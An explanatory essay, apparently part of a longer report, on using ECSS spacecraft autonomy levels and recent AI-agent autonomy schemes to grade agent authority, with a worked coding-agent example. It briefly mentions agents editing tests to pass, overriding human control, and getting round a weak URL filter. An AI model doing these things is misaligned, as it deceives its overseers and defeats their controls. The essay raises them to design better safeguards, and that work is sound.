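Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, want to use automation levels for prediction as well as description. They want to predict how a level will affect an operator's workload, performance and situation awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of what is happening. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that as automation increased, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people lost situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed.

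David Kaber reopened the question in a 2018 issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which also published replies from other researchers. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he discussed: that designers should avoid some levels, that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they address the wrong design question. Kaber still wanted to keep levels and make them more detailed. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), he explains that each level should come with a description of how people respond to it in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

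Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more detail wouldn't fix a faulty concept. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took the rank correlations for those four and used the same method on their own study, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator. The correlation is 1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls. For routine performance of the main task, the five correlations were −0.816, 0, 0, 0 and 1. In their own study, situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the usual prediction.

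Five studies with different tasks can't establish that levels have no effect on experts, and Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method they borrowed from the meta-analysis. But the results undermine any confident prediction for skilled operators, which a spacecraft designer would need.

Other replies were more favourable to levels. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the model he had helped create and argued that simplifying some parts and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Catherine Burns agreed with Kaber's article, but argued in *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) that the field needed richer models, more complex experiments and studies of people at work. Sheridan doubted that dividing tasks between people and machines could ever become a science, and expected the design of large systems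 to keep relying mostly on experience and trial and error.

The dispute over prediction has little effect on the ECSS definitions, since they make no claim about how controllers perform at E2 or E3. For the same reason, they do not help with the "automation conundrum" that Endsley describes in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, in which operators become less likely to notice critical information and take over successfully as automation becomes more reliable. Kaber has a similar worry about drivers, who may lose skills faster than engineers can automate the situations that require them.

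Spacecraft controllers face a similar problem. On an E3 mission that runs smoothly for two years, they seldom send commands one at a time. When the spacecraft then enters safe mode, ECSS requires the ground to manage its return to normal operations, so the controllers have to do their least practised work on a damaged spacecraft. Unlike a driver, they have hours to think and can consult stored telemetry. ECSS ensures that they have this time and information, but the E level does not indicate how much practice they need.

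### Who works with whom, and who answers for the result?

Some contributors to the 2018 debate thought "who does what" was too narrow a question. John Lee wanted designers to consider the whole network of people and automated systems, and Christopher Miller wanted them to study how people and machines negotiate tasks. According to Kaber, Neelam Naikar distinguished between who *does* a job and who *can* do it.

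By Naikar's distinction, the E scale is ambiguous. ECSS describes E2 by what the spacecraft can do, a "capability to store deferred commands", but E1 by how it is operated, with real-time control from the ground for normal operations. If a satellite has a fully tested scheduler but its controllers prefer to send each command in real time, it is E2 by capability and E1 by use. A contract should specify the capability, because that is what the builder delivers, while an operations plan should specify the use.

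The ECSS scale does little to describe cooperation between controllers and software. It has no term for a planner that suggests three plans and lets controllers choose, or for controllers who change one goal and leave the rest to the software. The requirements around the scale help somewhat by making the planner's inputs and outputs visible and its settings adjustable. But they treat the ground as a single party and don't specify what should happen if the scientists want to photograph a dust storm and the engineers want to save power.

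The history of car automation shows that responsibility can matter even more than cooperation. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, published in Communications of the ACM, Canellas and Haga (2020) argue that the levels used by the US road safety regulator are a liability for automated vehicles. They open with Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier. Tesla denied responsibility, saying that the crash could only have happened if Huang wasn't paying attention. Canellas and Haga also cite Sheridan, who said that he never meant his levels to be "a prescription for designing automation" and that the regulator's categories were a poor fit for their context.

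The ECSS levels don't assign responsibility either. If an E4 planner takes a picture that drains the battery, the level doesn't indicate whether responsibility lies with the builder who wrote the model, the operator who set the priorities or the customer who accepted both. The parties to a space mission already have contracts, so they can settle this before launch, which a driver and a car manufacturer rarely do. The telemetry then has to show which party's decision led to each command, which is another reason to have the planner label its own commands.

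Missy Cummings thought levels useful for classifying systems but not for designing them. ECSS largely uses its own levels to classify systems. This is useful at the start of a project, when a bidder can work out roughly what to price from a description such as "E2 with some E3". It becomes a problem only if the customer never replaces that description with a list of functions, conditions and response times.

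## Could the ECSS levels serve as a template for grading AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. Its authority is what it may do without asking a person first. The ECSS approach is useful for grading that authority because it separates execution, data and faults, and its accompanying requirements set time limits. The E scale transfers less well, since an agent that accepts a task in plain language is already at E4.

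### What existing schemes grade

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role it leaves to its user. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A developer could build the agent to work at any of five levels with the same model and tools.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
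|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research; the agent suggests searches and writes summaries on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences and feedback along the way. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only if it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval. |
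| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

They distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form and carry out an intention and depends partly on the available tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

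Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four separate scales. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much the agent can change its surroundings, and it counts for more in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity covers how far the agent can break a goal down and balance its parts, and generality covers the range of tasks it can handle. They graded four systems, each from 0 to 5:

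| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, although AlphaGo could only place stones on a board and Claude could operate a web browser.

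A third approach, from *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), grades an agent by how much control the model has over what the program does. At the lowest of the five levels, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between branches, then picks tools and their inputs, then controls which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

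Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at the top level, because complete freedom to write and run code could let an agent override human control. Coding agents are hard to place on this scale. An agent that writes and runs code inside a sealed test computer fits the short description of the top level, but the fuller definition refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", and the sealed computer is a constraint.

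No single scheme had become standard by 2026. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several autonomy scales, some based on the agent's role and others on the user's. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and requires stricter controls at higher levels. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026), Reavis, who heads the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, asks whether AI needs a clear set of levels like those in other industries.

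Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued guidance on agents in January 2026. According to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), the guidance recommends technical and non-technical measures and emphasises that people remain accountable. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, agents from other companies, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

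### How much authority people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines what users allow agents to do. Anthropic analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by its customers' agents. It also studied whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented staff from reading it.

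The median turn, from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

By default, Claude Code users have to approve each action. New users turned off this requirement in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed.

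Claude Code also stopped on its own, most often to offer the user a choice of approaches (35% of cases). Only 11% of these stops were to ask for approval or confirmation. In these sessions, the user was therefore more often a consultant than an approver, in Feng and colleagues' terms.

Among the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 in every million, appeared to be irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none, but it also leaves out any later review by a customer's staff, which Anthropic can't see.

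The figures come from one company's models, and almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test results fairly easily. They also cover a short period in a fast-changing field. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Approving every action over that much time would be a considerable burden.

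Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve each action an agent takes, and prefers to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. It sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but its data show that many experienced users stop approving each action when they have the choice.

### Applying the ECSS levels

At least one software developer, Gunndu, has already applied E1 to E4 to AI agents, in a blog post with sample code titled *Spacecraft Don't Trust Their Own Code. Neither Should Your AI Agent*. An E1 agent can read approved sources and do nothing else. E2 adds tool calls that people have approved in advance, E3 adds reactions to events, and E4 adds replanning. Separate code checks the agent's level before each action and blocks any action above that level.

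Gunndu's scheme is a reasonable way to introduce an agent gradually, but it changes the levels from grading who chooses the commands and when to grading what the agent may do. Under ECSS, even an E1 spacecraft can fire its thrusters if controllers send the command. Gunndu's code also describes E1 as the level where every action needs approval, but it never checks the setting it stores, so an E1 agent reads documents without approval.

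A closer mapping keeps the original meaning of the E levels and adds the rest of the ECSS scheme, including the fault levels withdrawn in 2025. The equivalents in this table are inferences from the ECSS definitions and are not part of any AI standard.

| ECSS term | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| E1 | A person orders each action at the time. |
| E2 | The agent runs a fixed script that people approved beforehand. |
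| E3 | Events set off rules or procedures that people wrote beforehand. |
| E4 | A person sets a goal and the agent works out the actions. |
| D1 | The log contains essential events, such as errors, approvals and blocked actions. |
| D2 | The log contains every instruction, tool call, result and change. |
| F1 | After an error, the agent leaves its work in a safe state and waits. |
| F2 | After an error, the agent repairs the problem and continues. |
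| Period of nominal operations | The longest the agent may work without a review by a person |
| Ground response time | How long the agent must be able to wait safely for an answer |

If a user clicks "yes" to approve each command Claude Code proposes, the arrangement is E4 with an approval step rather than E1, because the software still chooses the commands.

Levels for agents would also set a maximum period without review, where ECSS sets a minimum. A spacecraft must be able to continue alone for that minimum because contact may be impossible, whereas an agent's owner can usually reach it at any time and wants to limit how long it runs unobserved. The nearest ECSS mechanism to such a limit is the timer that starts a recovery when no telecommand arrives. A similar timer could stop an agent's work if nobody has reviewed it for eight hours, provided that only people can change the setting.

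The fault levels also need care, because ECSS requires the configuration that fault handling leaves behind to be predictable, and a language model may repair the same error differently each time. An F2 agent could meet the requirement by using a fixed script to restore the last working version before it tries again. ECSS also requires failure detection to be independent of normal control. For a coding agent, that suggests using tests the agent can't edit, since it could otherwise make a failing test pass by changing the test.

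### One coding agent, two deployments

Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent to find out why some orders include tax twice. In the first deployment, the agent works on a developer's laptop with a copy of the shop's code, invented orders and no internet connection. The developer approves every command and can edit the agent's work.

In the second deployment, the same agent looks after the live shop overnight. When an alert about wrong totals starts it, the agent finds the cause and writes a correction. A preset script then tests and releases the new version. The agent needs a person's approval only to refund customers. The details are invented.

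| | On the laptop | Overnight on the live shop |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | E4, with approval of each command | E3 for starting on an alert, E4 for writing the correction, E2 for releasing it |
| Data | D1 | D2 |
| Faults | F1: stops after a failed test | F2: restores the old version and tries again, up to three times |
| Longest time without review | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
| Safe waiting time for an answer | Unlimited | At least 8 hours |
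| Feng and colleagues | L2 | L4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | 2 | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: efficacy | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | One of the top two levels | One of the top two levels |

A manager who looked only at the execution row could be misled, because the agent is at E4 in both deployments while it writes the correction. Most of the difference is in the other ECSS rows. D1 is enough on the laptop, where the developer sees each command. The overnight deployment needs D2, because nobody is watching and the company needs the complete record in the morning.

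Even so, none of the ECSS rows shows how many people a mistake could affect. If the shop takes 500 orders an hour and the agent releases a bad correction at 22:00, 4,000 customers could have wrong bills by 06:00, while the same mistake on the laptop would affect none. Only the efficacy grade reflects this difference, and its environment categories don't quite fit the live shop, which acts without a human intermediary but isn't a physical place.

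### What the ECSS approach would add

Separate scales for execution and fault handling allow combinations that a single scale leaves out. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, an L4 agent asks for help when it can't get past an obstacle, while an L5 agent keeps trying until it finds a way, so fault handling changes along with autonomy. On the ECSS scales, the shop could let its agent plan freely all night but require it to stop at the first failed release, which would make it E4 and F1. This makes sense for a company that trusts the agent to find errors but worries about what it might do to get round an obstacle.

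ECSS also specifies time periods in numbers, which none of the three schemes from 2025 does in its levels. An L4 agent might work for two minutes or two weeks without asking a question. A time limit is easy to enforce, and Anthropic's figures suggest that a 45-minute limit on each turn would have affected only slightly more than one in a thousand Claude Code turns in January 2026.

Time is a rough measure, though, because software can do a great deal in ten minutes. Anthropic mentions a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as fast, which would allow more work within the same time limit. Gunndu suggests limits on the number of actions and the amount of money, which would help.

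The third advantage is that the ground keeps the same power to switch off individual functions at every ECSS level. In Feng and colleagues' levels, user control shrinks as autonomy rises. At L3 the user may have no direct way to take over, and at L5 the user has only an emergency off-switch. They accept that the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

The overnight agent doesn't have to give up control in this way. An engineer who wakes at 03:00 could disable releases and let the agent keep looking for the cause. But, as with a spacecraft out of contact, the override may come too late, because the engineer has to wake up first and a command to delete a database may take less than a second.

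### Where the levels fit badly

#### Agents start at the top of the E scale

Spacecraft engineers have usually had to add functions before a spacecraft that runs stored schedules can plan its own activities. An AI agent operates at E4 as soon as a user types "fix the tax error". Agents therefore start at a level that ECSS leaves almost undefined, and the detail it gives for the lower levels covers stages they skip.

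The best reply is to grade each function separately. The shop's agent writes corrections at E4 but releases them at E2, through a script that people wrote. A company can move any other sensitive function down the scale in the same way. It can also divide E4 by user role, for example "E4 with the user as approver". This works, but much of the grading then depends on the user roles instead of the E scale.

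A related problem is that an agent could get a low autonomy grade on either scale without any person being involved, if it consults a second agent before every step. ECSS includes computers on Earth in the ground segment, which is why Perseverance's AI-planned drives were only E2, and Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI agent. The shop can avoid this problem by specifying that reviews and approvals must come from a person.

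#### The levels ignore reach and irreversibility

In its study of tool calls, Anthropic had Claude score risk and autonomy separately, from 1 to 10. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk but only 2.9 for autonomy. Automated checks that a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but they show that an autonomy grade can be a poor predictor of harm.

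Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risk increases with autonomy. That is plausible for one agent with fixed tools in a fixed environment, since a person has fewer chances to catch its mistakes as it becomes more autonomous. But risk also depends on what an agent can access, so an L4 agent on an isolated laptop isn't necessarily more dangerous than an L2 agent with access to a company's bank account.

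To remedy this, a company could use the ECSS classes of critical functions as a further axis. ECSS ranks locally critical functions below mission-critical ones. A locally critical function run in the wrong context can degrade the functions around it, but nothing at a higher level. For the shop, restarting the page of product suggestions would be locally critical, and deleting the only copy of the order records would be mission-critical. Mission-critical actions would need two steps, and a person would take the last one, using a password the agent doesn't have.

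An agent's commands are harder to classify than a spacecraft's. Engineers can permanently mark the command that fires a pyrotechnic device as critical, but a command to delete a folder is harmless in the laptop's test copy and disastrous on the live server. The shop therefore has to classify the folder, database or account that a command affects, as well as the command.

#### Nobody can list everything an agent might do

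A coding agent's possible actions are even harder to list than those of an E4 spacecraft. An on-board planner usually builds its plans from a fixed set of telecommands, while a coding agent can write a new program and run it.

The company can still restrict what the agent can reach. An agent on a laptop with no network connection can't email customers, whatever program it writes. The company has to make sure the connection is absent, but it doesn't have to predict the program.

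Gunndu's code shows why the location of the barrier matters. One of its safety checks blocks any action whose target begins with "http", as web addresses usually do. An action aimed at an email address would pass the check, and so would one for which the programmer forgot to supply a target. If the agent can also run programs it has written, those programs may bypass the check. A block in the network itself would stop all of these.

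Restrictions of this kind make an agent less useful, since an agent with no access to the live shop can't repair it overnight. The company therefore has to give the agent some access, and its behaviour within that access remains open-ended.

#### A level describes a design, not how well it works

Two agents can both be graded E4, D2 and F2 even if one repairs nearly every fault and the other makes half of them worse. Small differences in reliability matter in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake completes 50 steps without error about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 95%.

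Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" that measures how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. Otherwise the testers repeat the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and so on, until it succeeds. The test is useful, but it mixes the agent's reliability with its design. An agent built without any way for users to help can fail the first round, and the later rounds make no sense for such an agent.

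The ECSS levels avoid that confusion because they don't measure performance. The shop could first set the overnight agent's levels, then run it at those levels on 200 past faults in a copy of the shop. This would give a success rate for that one design and a count of the faults it made worse.

Such a result soon goes out of date if the developer changes the model. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. If any of these changed, the certificate would have to be renewed. The shop would therefore need to renew its agent's certificate to move the agent from the laptop to the live service, even if the agent's code hadn't changed.
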